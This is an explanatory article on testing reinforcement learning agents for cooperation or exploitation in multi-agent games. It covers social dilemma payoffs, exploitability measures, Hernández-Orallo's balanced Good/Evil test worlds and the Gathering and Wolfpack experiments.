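# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents cooperate with or exploit others in multi-agent environments

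## What these tests are and the game theory behind them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. When several agents share a world, an agent can raise its reward by working with the others or by taking from them. A multi-agent test of cooperation puts a trained agent into a simulated world with other agents and records whether it cooperates with them or exploits them.

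The game Gathering, from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), shows why these tests need other agents. Two players collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back after a while. Players can also fire a beam, and a player who is hit twice disappears from the map for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no reward in itself, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

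Suppose two agents each finish a game with the same score, 50 apples. The first left its co-player alone, and the co-player also picked 50. The second kept shooting its co-player out of the orchard, so it spent some time aiming instead of picking, and the co-player finished with 10.

If a tester puts each agent alone in the same orchard, even the difference in their behaviour can disappear. The second agent has no chance to use what it learned to do when it meets a rival, so both agents may simply pick apples. The tester has to add a co-player and also record what the co-player earned, because the tested agent's own total is 50 apples either way.

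### The learning loop, with one agent and with several

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The world changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In Gathering, the observation is a coloured image of the nearby squares, and the eight actions are stepping in one of four directions, rotating left or right, firing the beam and standing still. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and the rule may involve chance.

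An episode is one complete run, which lasts 1,000 steps in Gathering, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the default in Gathering, an apple collected 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple collected now. The undiscounted total is often easier to interpret in test results.

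Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with a version of Q-learning, one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. For every action a in every situation s, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes that action now and the actions with the highest estimates from then on. After each step it updates the estimate using the result: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and α controls the size of the update. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new situation is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 2 to 2.17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it also tries actions it would otherwise neglect. When there are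 too many situations for a table, a neural network computes the estimates.

That formula has no term for other agents. A co-player counts only as part of the environment, and an unusual part, since it may be learning too. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) argued for a more general model, the Markov game, which extends the same loop to several agents. They all act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together, and each agent has its own reward function. A Markov game with only one agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and one with only one state is a matrix game, a table of payoffs that the players may face repeatedly.

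A standard single-agent problem always has a policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. Littman pointed out that many Markov games have no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on the other players. A test in such a game therefore measures an agent's return only against particular co-players, which is why formal definitions of social intelligence average over many possible ones.

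### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

How much a test can show depends on how the agents' rewards are related. If all agents receive the same reward, an agent that lowers its partner's reward also lowers its own. A bad result in this case suggests poor skill or coordination, and a good result does not show how the agent would treat a partner whose interests differed from its own.

Fully opposed rewards have the reverse problem, because playing well means taking from the other player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cooperation brings no benefit in such games.

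Games with mixed rewards, also known as general-sum games, fall between these because the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses football to show how easily such a game arises. Teammates all want the team to win, but if each player also gets a bonus for every goal they score, a player may shoot when a pass would have served the team better. An agent in such a game can earn reward by cooperating or by putting its own gain ahead of the group's, so its choice provides information that the other two kinds of game cannot.

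### Four payoffs and four inequalities

The mixed games that matter most here are social dilemmas, where each agent is tempted or afraid into a choice that leaves everyone worse off than mutual cooperation. The smallest version has two players who each either cooperate or defect, and four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if four conditions hold:

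1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition ensures that players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 7, R were 3 and S were 0, two players who took turns would average 3.5 each, more than from steady cooperation, and "cooperate" would be the wrong name for the action that earns 3.

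The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4 meets every condition: 3 > 1, 3 > 0, 6 > 4, and both halves of the last condition hold, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Whatever the partner does, a player scores one point more by defecting. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

Two other games separate greed from fear. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the three games compare as follows.

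| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but against a defector it does better to give way and get 1 than to collide and get 0, so only greed can motivate defection. In Stag Hunt, the highest payoff is the 4 that comes from hunting together, so the only reason to defect is the worry that the partner will defect.

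(Greed and fear are names for differences between payoffs. An algorithm can respond to both without having either emotion.)

Comparing expected payoffs can help explain why an agent defects. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating in Chicken has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p and defecting has 4p, so defecting is better when p is above one half. In Stag Hunt the two expressions are swapped, so defecting is better only when p is below one half. Greed can therefore explain why an agent defects against a reliably cooperative partner in Chicken. In Stag Hunt, defecting against such a partner lowers the agent's expected payoff, and the likelier explanations are that the agent has not learned the game or that it learned to distrust others from earlier partners.

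### Cooperation, defection, exploitation and exploitability

In a matrix game, "cooperate" and "defect" are each a single action, but Gathering has no such actions, so the words have to describe whole policies. Leibo and colleagues extend the four inequalities to dilemmas that unfold over time by replacing single payoffs with long-run returns.

Cooperation means following a policy that yields a good joint outcome when others follow it too, even though a different policy may tempt the agent. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines cooperative policies more strictly, as those that maximise the sum of both players' returns. Defection means following a policy that gives up the good joint outcome, out of greed or fear of being exploited. Exploitation is narrower and means increasing one's own return by lowering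 that of a cooperating co-player.

An agent can therefore defect without exploiting anyone. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Two PPO agents ended up with a combined 2 points per round, or 1 each, which is the payoff for mutual defection, and neither gained from it. Against a partner with a fixed cooperative policy, a PPO agent averaged 3.7 points and the partner 0.7. Compared with mutual cooperation, the PPO agent gained 0.7 and its partner lost 2.3. The algorithm and the game were the same in both runs, but exploitation occurred only in the second, where the partner was cooperative.

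An agent's cooperation can depend even more sharply on its partner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose learning rule was itself learned. They paired it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a naive learner, which treats its partner's policy as fixed whenever it updates its own. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When two copies of the agent played each other, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Testing only one of these pairings would have given a badly incomplete description of the agent.

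Which agent finished ahead is a poor guide to whether it exploited the other. An agent that defects against a cooperator in Stag Hunt wins 3 to 0, but scores one point less than it would have through mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues' agent beat every opponent head to head in Stag Hunt but came fifth of seven on total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it lost six of its eight match-ups but came first.

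An agent that is bad at finding apples leaves plenty for its co-player, so it can look generous. A solo run is useful here because it shows whether the agent can gather apples at all.

Exploitability measures how much a co-player trained to take advantage of the tested agent can gain at its expense. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on policies in the form of decision trees, defines it as the best return the other agents could achieve against the fixed tested agent, minus the return they ordinarily get. To estimate it, the tester freezes the tested agent and trains a fresh opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. Once every other player is frozen, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains. A large gain proves that the tested agent has a weakness, but a small gain may only mean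 that the opponent failed to find the best attack.

Littman ran an early test of this kind on a two-player grid version of soccer. Two policies trained by Q-learning won more than 99% of their completed games against a player that moved at random, but none against challengers trained to beat them.

In a zero-sum game such as soccer, the challenger gains exactly what the victim loses. With mixed rewards, the two amounts can differ. When an agent defects on an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gains 1 point and the victim loses 3. A careful tester reports both amounts, along with the baseline used to measure them. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) measures an adversary's gain relative to the fair payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the 3 points from mutual cooperation, and averages it over a fixed pool of adversaries. An agent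 that always defects scores very well on this measure because no adversary can get more than 1 point against it, so low exploitability means little unless the agent also cooperates with someone.

### Three reference strategies

Testers use three simple strategies for repeated games as baselines: always-cooperate, always-defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Lerer and Peysakhovich list tit-for-tat's advantages: it limits how much a defector can gain at its expense, earns the full cooperative payoff with other conditional cooperators, lets cooperation resume after an accidental defection, and is simple enough for a partner to see that defecting will not benefit it. Whether cooperation resumes depends on the partner, though. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting, each copying the other's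 last move, until another accident breaks the cycle.

Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, without accidents, the strategy in each row earns these totals against the strategy in each column.

| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner. It either ties at 30 or loses 9 to 13, but it still has the highest average of the three strategies, with 23 against 21 for always-defect and 20 for always-cooperate. Lee and colleagues recall the same pattern from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which tit-for-tat won on total score without beating a single opponent. The averages depend on which strategies the partners use, and without tit-for-tat among them, always-defect has the highest average, at 25.

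The problem from the orchard also appears in the table. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 30 with a cooperator and 30 with tit-for-tat, and they make the same move in every round of those games. Only the always-defect column distinguishes always-cooperate, which anyone can exploit, from tit-for-tat, which retaliates.

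## Building a world of moving objects that give and take reward

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no map, and the apples in Gathering grow in fixed places. Each is also a single hand-designed game, so an agent may do well only because the game suits it. Using one procedure to generate many random worlds reduces this risk. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernandez-Orallo, 2010) proposes such a procedure, the environment class Λ (lambda).

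He wanted an intelligence test that would work for people, animals and machines. The first Λ tests assessed one agent at a time. They are useful here because the rewards come from two moving objects, one that gives and one that takes away, and because the tester knows in advance what a score of zero means. When his group later put several learning agents into the same worlds to compare competition with cooperation, parts of the original design stopped working.

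### Cells, actions and two moving sources of reward

*Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010), written in Spanish, gives the fullest account of the rules. Insa Cabrera also wrote the first program to run them. A world consists of numbered cells and a small set of actions. In every cell, each action leads either to another cell or back to the same one. At least one action must leave the agent where it is, at least two must lead to different cells, and every cell must be reachable from every other. The layout is otherwise unrestricted. For example, action 1 might lead from cell 3 to cell 7 and from cell 7 to cell 2.

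In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) rejected a square grid, though it would be easier to picture, because people and many animals have built-in abilities for navigating one. A programmer could also give an artificial agent ready-made functions for distance and direction, which would raise its score without making it more intelligent.

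Two special objects, called Good and Evil, move around the map. At every step, Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one. The tested agent collects whatever reward is in the cell it enters, and the reward in that cell then drops to zero. Uncollected rewards halve at each step, so both objects leave a trail that fades from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Good and Evil cannot share a cell. If both try to enter the same one, a random one moves and the other stays put. The agent can see where all the objects and agents are, but not the rewards. Its score is its average reward per step.

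In Hernández-Orallo's full design, short programs made of rewriting rules generate both the map and the objects' behaviour, so an object could in principle follow any strategy a computer can carry out. The versions his group ran are simpler. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) drew the number of cells at random from 2 to 9, with each size half as likely as the one before it. They then drew the number of actions and picked a random destination for each action in each cell. About half of all worlds generated this way have only two cells, but for their main experiments they set the size themselves, mostly at 3 or 9 cells.

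Good and Evil follow a string of random digits such as 203210200. Each digit is an action, so they take action 2, stay where they are (action 0), take action 3 and so on, then start again when the digits run out. If the next action is not available in a cell, the object stays there for that step. After each digit the string ends with a fixed probability (1 in 100 in this study), so the average string had about 100 digits.

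### Four steps in a four-cell world

One example world is a ring of four cells with two actions: 0 means stay, and 1 means go to the next cell, with cell 4 leading back to cell 1. Good starts in cell 1, Evil in cell 3 and the tested agent in cell 4. Good and Evil both repeat the pattern 110, which is two moves forward and one pause.

In Insa Cabrera's program, a fresh reward is worth +1 or −1, and everyone in a cell, including Good and Evil, splits its reward equally. At the start of each step, Good and Evil drop their rewards. Then Good, Evil and the agent move at the same time, and the agent collects its share. The table gives the reward in each cell just before the moves.

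| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Good and Evil | Agent | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | move on | 4 to 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | move on | 1 to 2 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | pause | 2 to 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 | move on | stays in 3 | +1 |

In the first two steps the agent enters the cell that Good has just left and takes the whole reward. In the third step Good pauses, so the agent runs into it and gets only half. In the fourth step, an agent that has learned the pattern stays in cell 3 and collects what Good leaves there. An agent that always moves forward enters cell 4 together with Good and gets half of what remains of Evil's trail, or −0.125. The agent in the table earns 3.5 points in four steps, an average of 0.875.

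Had the agent started in cell 2, one step behind Evil, the same four actions would have earned exactly −3.5.

### Why Good and Evil must behave alike

Good and Evil have the same program because of that mirror image. Suppose a tester runs a session twice, swapping Good and Evil the second time but keeping every chance event the same. An agent that acts at random ignores which is which, so it makes the same moves and every reward changes sign. The program assigns the starting cells by chance, so both versions are equally likely and a random agent earns zero on average. A world with this property is called a balanced environment. The other objects must also be unable to tell Good from Evil, or they could treat the two differently and break the symmetry.

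Insa Cabrera showed that a small change in how Good moves can unbalance a world, even when the rewards stay at +1 and −1. In a normal four-cell world, where Good and Evil both moved at random, a random agent averaged −0.0002 over sessions of a million steps. When he kept Good in one place and let Evil keep moving, the agent's average fell to −0.086, because it had to share every positive reward with Good but could still pick up the negative rewards Evil left behind without sharing them. When he instead made Good try to change cells at every step, the average rose to 0.052.

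Balance is an average over starting positions, so a single session can still be unfair. Insa Cabrera describes a ring of three cells in which Good and Evil step right whenever the agent shares a cell with one of them and otherwise step left. From one starting position, the agent can meet Evil but never Good, even though both run the same program. The full design remedies this by repeatedly swapping their positions, each time after a random number of steps.

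Luck can also affect scores in short tests. In a six-cell world, the random agent averaged 0.16 over ten sessions of five steps each, which a tester could easily mistake for a little skill. Over a million steps, it averaged −0.002.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain that balance makes scores from different worlds comparable. An agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero in every balanced world, so a tester can average results from worlds of different sizes. If all rewards are positive instead, an agent's total grows with the length of the session even when it has learned nothing. And if random play earns 0.3 in one world and −0.2 in another, a score of 0.1 is poor in the first and respectable in the second, so an average of the two means very little. *Measuring universal intelligence* also notes that an agent can cheat in a balanced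 world by acting at random until its average happens to be positive and then stopping, which a fixed number of steps prevents.

Their other requirement is that a world must be reward-sensitive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must still have two courses of action that would bring different total rewards within some set number of steps. This rules out what they call heaven and hell points, where the agent keeps receiving good or bad rewards whatever it does. Draughts fails because in some positions the player loses whichever move they make. A scoring rule that gives more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25 would fix this.

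The requirement still allows irreversible mistakes. An agent may go through a door and never get back, as long as its behaviour still affects its reward on the other side. The requirement prevents any part of a session from being wasted. If an agent could get permanently stuck after 50 steps of a 10,000-step session, the other 9,950 steps would only repeat the consequences of an early accident, and the tester could tell almost nothing from the final average about what the agent had learned.

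A tester can also make these worlds harder while keeping them balanced. In an eight-cell world, Insa Cabrera tested a simple agent that moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it. Its average reward was 0.74 when Good and Evil made one move per step, 0.47 when they made two and 0.40 when they made four. The random agent's average stayed close to zero throughout.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

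Before comparing machines with people, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo ran four simple agents for 10,000 steps in an eight-cell world. The random agent's score settled at 0. The "trivial follower", which moves to Good's cell when it is adjacent and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil, scored close to 0.5. Q-learning climbed slowly to about 0.625, overtaking the follower because it could learn where Good would move next. An "oracle" with access to Good's next position reached about 0.83. Across a larger set of worlds, more complex maps and patterns lowered Q-learning's score but barely affected the other three.

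The next study, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), made these results look less sensible. It tested Q-learning and 20 people, aged 20 to 50 and recruited from a university department, in the same seven worlds of 3 to 9 cells. Sessions ranged from 20 steps in the smallest world to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 steps, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. In this version old rewards vanished at once instead of halving, so there was no trail, and the way to earn a reward was to end a step in the same cell as Good.

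The display was meant to give neither side an advantage. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull and crossbones to mark Evil, so they had to work out which symbol was which. An arrow showed whether their last reward was positive or negative.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and people earned 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells. Both groups did worse when the movement pattern was more complex, as measured by how far a standard compression program could shorten it. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

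Twenty pairs of results cannot prove that two groups are equal, and some details of the set-up favoured the program. Its Q-learning settings were the best of 400 combinations, each tested over 1,000 sessions. However, people could carry experience from one world to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

The authors took the result as a sign that the test was not general enough, rather than as evidence that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university researcher. They wrote that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". They mainly suspected the choice of worlds. A recipe that favours short descriptions mostly produces simple patterns, and Good and Evil went through their digits without reacting to anything the player did. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later added that the worlds were small enough for Q-learning to store in a table, that there was no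 noise, and that people could reuse little of what they learned because the seven exercises were independent. Both papers name the lack of social behaviour as a likely gap.

The worlds were balanced and reward-sensitive, and the scores were comparable, yet the test failed to separate two kinds of player that the researchers were sure were different. These properties make a score interpretable, but a test of cooperation also needs a world with situations that require cooperation.

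### Adding other agents

The next step was to put more agents in the world. Insa Cabrera had tried this on a small scale by placing the random agent and the agent that chases Good in the same eight-cell world. Over a million steps, the random agent's average reward fell from about 0 to −0.07. The chaser took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones, so the random agent now landed on more bad cells than good ones. The chaser's average also fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, because it sometimes had to share rewards.

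So the world was no longer balanced, although Good and Evil still followed the same rules. The symmetry argument fails as soon as one of the other agents can tell Good from Evil and acts on the difference. This is true however the tested agent learns, even if it is a modern neural network. A score of zero in such a world may be better than chance. One remedy is to measure the chance score again by running a random agent in the tested agent's place, with the same co-players, and to report how far the tested agent's score exceeds it.

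*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a larger set of experiments on how co-players of different ability change a test. One aim was to inform the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a proposal for choosing co-players by simulated evolution. All the worlds had nine cells, and each experiment averaged results over 100 worlds. Uncollected rewards halved at each step, and Good and Evil now avoided cells that other agents occupied.

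They used six agents. The random agent, the follower and the oracle had fixed rules, while Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning learned and kept their estimates in tables. SARSA works like Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available, so the estimates reflect the agent's occasional random moves. QV-learning keeps a second table with a value for each situation as a whole and uses it to update its action estimates.

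With several agents in a world, the designer has to decide who gets the reward when they meet. The study used three rules:

- Under split rewards, agents in the same cell divide its reward equally, and each keeps its own share.
- Under pooled rewards, every agent receives the average of what all the agents collected in that step.
- Under team rewards, each team pools what its members collect, and the teams compete.

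Suppose agents A and B both enter a cell worth +1 while agent C enters a cell worth −0.5. The three rules give them the following rewards.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pooled across all | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Teams: A and C against B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The paper describes split rewards as purely competitive and pooled rewards as purely cooperative, and team rewards combine the two. None of these arrangements gives an agent a cooperative partner it could profit from betraying, so the results below show how well agents perform around other agents but cannot show whether an agent would exploit them.

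### The learners' collapse

When tested alone, the agents behaved much as before. The random agent averaged 0, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5, and the oracle did best. The three learners improved slowly and came near the follower's average only after 10,000 steps.

All six agents then shared one world, with split rewards. The oracle and the follower earned less than they had alone, as expected with six agents sharing one supply. The random agent dropped slightly below zero. Surprisingly, all three learners fell to the random agent's level.

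The follower's results suggest that strong rivals were not the cause. It faced the same oracle and still collected a good share of the rewards, so the oracle had left some to win. When the experiment was repeated without the oracle and the follower, leaving only the three learners and the random agent, none of the learners had reached even 0.02 after 10,000 steps.

Their explanation is that company made the tables too large. A table-based learner treats every arrangement of agents on the map as a separate situation and learns about each one from scratch. A rough count shows how quickly the number grows. In a nine-cell world, Good and Evil can occupy two different cells in 72 ways and the learner can be in any of nine cells, which makes 648 arrangements. Each additional agent multiplies that by nine:

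| Other agents in the world | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| None | 648 |
| 2 | 52,488 |
| 3 | 472,392 |
| 5 | about 38 million |

In 10,000 steps, a learner on its own can visit each arrangement about 15 times on average. With five others present, it will never see the great majority of arrangements, and it needs a separate estimate for every action in each one. The follower avoids this problem because it looks only for Good and Evil.

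A random co-player is especially unhelpful here because it makes the table nine times larger, though it is no threat as a rival and its position doesn't help predict where Good will go next. With the random agent removed and 100,000 steps to learn, Q-learning and SARSA rose to nearly 0.2 and QV-learning to around 0.1. The paper treats this as confirmation of its explanation. The result fits that explanation well, but the experiment changed the length of the session as well as removing the random agent, so it does not show how much of the recovery came from the removal. Running the same four agents for 100,000 steps would have separated the two effects.

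Differences between worlds also support this. The authors estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of its map and movement pattern. In the simplest worlds, Q-learning and SARSA did very well even with other learners present. They suggest that the difficulty of a social world is the complexity of the world itself plus whatever the other agents add.

A tester could mistake this kind of failure for a social one. The solo run from the orchard example helps only partly, because these learners passed it and then failed when other agents were present. A simple scripted agent, such as the follower, is also worth including. If the follower earns a good return among the same co-players and the learner does not, the rewards were available and the problem lies with the learner.

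The collapse occurred in agents that learn with tables, so it may not carry over to current agents. A neural network can apply what it has learned in one arrangement to similar ones, and it may learn that some agent's position does not affect its reward. The 2012 experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a modern learner would fail in a nine-cell world with five others. They also do not show that it would cope, because a network still has to learn what to ignore and the study did not test one.

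The paper guesses that if someone repeated the 2011 comparison with a few simple co-players in the world, people would cope and the performance of the table-based learners would collapse, revealing the gap that the first comparison missed. The paper does not include that experiment.

### Pooled rewards and the silent team member

With all six agents present, the learners did about as badly with pooled rewards as they had in competition, even though nobody gained by getting in anyone else's way. The reason was the same in both cases, because the number of arrangements does not depend on how the rewards are shared.

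With only the three learners and the random agent, average results after 10,000 steps were worse than in competition. The paper's explanation is that an agent can no longer tell what its own action achieved. In the table of rewards above, agent C walks into a bad cell but receives +0.17 because A and B did well in the same step, so C's learning rule makes it slightly more likely to repeat the move. With a random agent in the pool, part of every reward also depends on moves that follow no pattern.

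Without the random agent and over 100,000 steps, the result reversed, and the average was slightly better under pooling than in competition. SARSA gained the most from pooling, Q-learning gained less, and QV-learning coped worst. Pooling gives the agents something to learn in the long run. Because two agents that enter the same cell collect its reward only once between them, the group earns more if they spread out, even if some settle for less attractive cells. The paper suggests that this might explain why Q-learning and SARSA, which were almost indistinguishable in competition, performed differently under pooling. It also suggests that SARSA benefits from taking more states and actions into account, but it does not test either idea.

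Unlike the table's rapid growth, this problem comes from the reward itself, so replacing the table with a network doesn't recover the information lost in averaging. An agent that uses a network and receives only the group's average reward still can't determine its own contribution from a single step. It may need fewer steps to average out the noise, and designers can give it extra information.

The last experiment set a team of two Q-learning agents against a team of two SARSA agents for 100,000 steps, with the members of each team pooling their rewards. The two teams did about equally well, but in each team one member earned about 0.13 while the other stayed close to zero. Each member therefore learned from a team average of roughly half the better member's earnings.

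Part of that gap may come from how the authors drew the graph. They always labelled the better result in a team as the first member's and the worse as the second's, which creates a difference even between identical agents. If someone rolls two fair dice many times and sorts each pair, the higher die averages about 4.5 and the lower about 2.5. The effect is large if the authors sorted the members separately in each of the 100 worlds and small if they sorted them once over the whole experiment, but they do not specify which they did. They regarded the difference as very significant but did not compare it with what sorting alone would produce.

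If the gap is real, it has several possible explanations. The weaker member may be relying on its partner's work, since pooling gives it the same reward whether or not it collects anything. It may be helping in a way that its own total does not record, by keeping out of its partner's way so that the two never split a cell. Or it may have learned nothing, since its partner's successes reward it for whatever it happens to be doing. The paper reports that this agent's role was unclear.

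Their records of individual rewards at least exposed the question, which a single team score would have hidden. Testers who pool rewards for learning can still log what each agent collected before pooling. Telling a freeloader from a helpful partner takes more than that log. Methods that credit individual team members are meant for this, but a simple first check is to replace the weaker member with an agent that always stays in its cell. If the team's total does not change, the weaker member was contributing nothing.

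## Building a temptation to exploit others

An agent that left its co-players alone in the Good and Evil worlds may have had nothing to gain from them. A test can reveal exploitation only if the world has actions that both lower a co-player's return and raise the agent's own.

Whether Gathering meets the second condition depends on how fast the apples grow. Suppose each player can pick at most one apple every two steps. If the orchard produces an apple every five steps, it yields 20 apples in 100 steps, and two equally quick players get 10 each. A player who shoots the other out of the game for those 100 steps gets all 20, minus any it missed while aiming. If the orchard produces an apple every step, each player picks 50 in 100 steps whether or not the other is there, and shooting only wastes time.

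In the rich orchard, the best policy is to pick apples and never fire, both for a purely selfish agent and for one that values its co-player's apples as much as its own. Good behaviour in an environment where defection earns no extra reward therefore proves, at most, that the agent is competent at earning its own reward. It is not evidence of how the agent would treat the same co-player in the poor orchard.

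### A definition for games that take time

A designer needs to check that the temptation exists, and can do so using Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sequential social dilemma. The definition starts with a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. The designer takes a policy from each set and a starting state s, then calculates the payoffs R, P, S and T as expected discounted returns, with whole policies in place of single actions. For example, R(s) is what each player gets when both follow the cooperative policy from state s.

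The four numbers form an empirical payoff matrix, called empirical because testers estimate it by playing many games. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the numbers satisfy the social dilemma inequalities for at least one starting state.

Sorting the policies takes some judgement, because agents can be aggressive to different degrees. The definition uses a measure of behaviour, α, and two thresholds, α_c and α_d. A policy is cooperative if its α is below α_c and defecting if its α is above α_d. If α is the share of steps on which an agent fires, and the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.3 (invented numbers), an agent that fires on 5% of steps is a cooperator, one that fires on 40% is a defector, and one that fires on 20% is neither and falls outside the definition.

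"Social dilemma" describes a game together with two sets of policies, so the same map can be a social dilemma with one pair of policy sets but not with another.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how many steps a picked apple takes to grow back and how many steps a tagged player stays out of the game. Each agent trained its own neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, by Q-learning for 40 million steps. The researchers then divided the number of times each agent fired by the time both players were in the game, because an agent alone on the map has no one to tag.

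Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a tag removed the rival for a long time. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later in training, it almost always rose.

To estimate the payoff matrices, the researchers took their cooperators from the settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and their defectors from the settings with scarce apples and long time-outs. They then played these policies against each other at every combination of settings. Most combinations that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to have the apples to oneself. The fear arises because two aggressive players keep tagging each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing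 an aggressive one never does.

A cooperator trained where apples were plentiful may also have had little practice at dodging, so the estimated sucker's payoff could be lower than what a more experienced peaceful player would get.

In Wolfpack, by contrast, agents cooperate by acting together. Two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, and each gets more if both are there. This is supposedly because two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the size of the group reward relative to the reward for a lone capture. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so a score of 0 means the wolves always shared the catch and 1 means they always hunted alone.

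A wider radius and a larger group reward both led to more shared captures. In some runs the wolves met first and then hunted together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

### Same payoffs, opposite responses

Both games therefore contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, and from the payoff matrices alone one would expect agents to behave similarly in both. Leibo and colleagues tested this by changing the agents instead of the environments.

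| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Falls | Falls |
| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

The first row makes sense for Gathering because tagging a rival brings no immediate reward, only extra apples later. When apples were very abundant, though, even the far-sighted agents did not learn to tag rivals, as in the rich orchard above. For the second row, the researchers suggest that extra experience improves a Gathering agent's dodging more than its aim, and helps wolves learn to coordinate.

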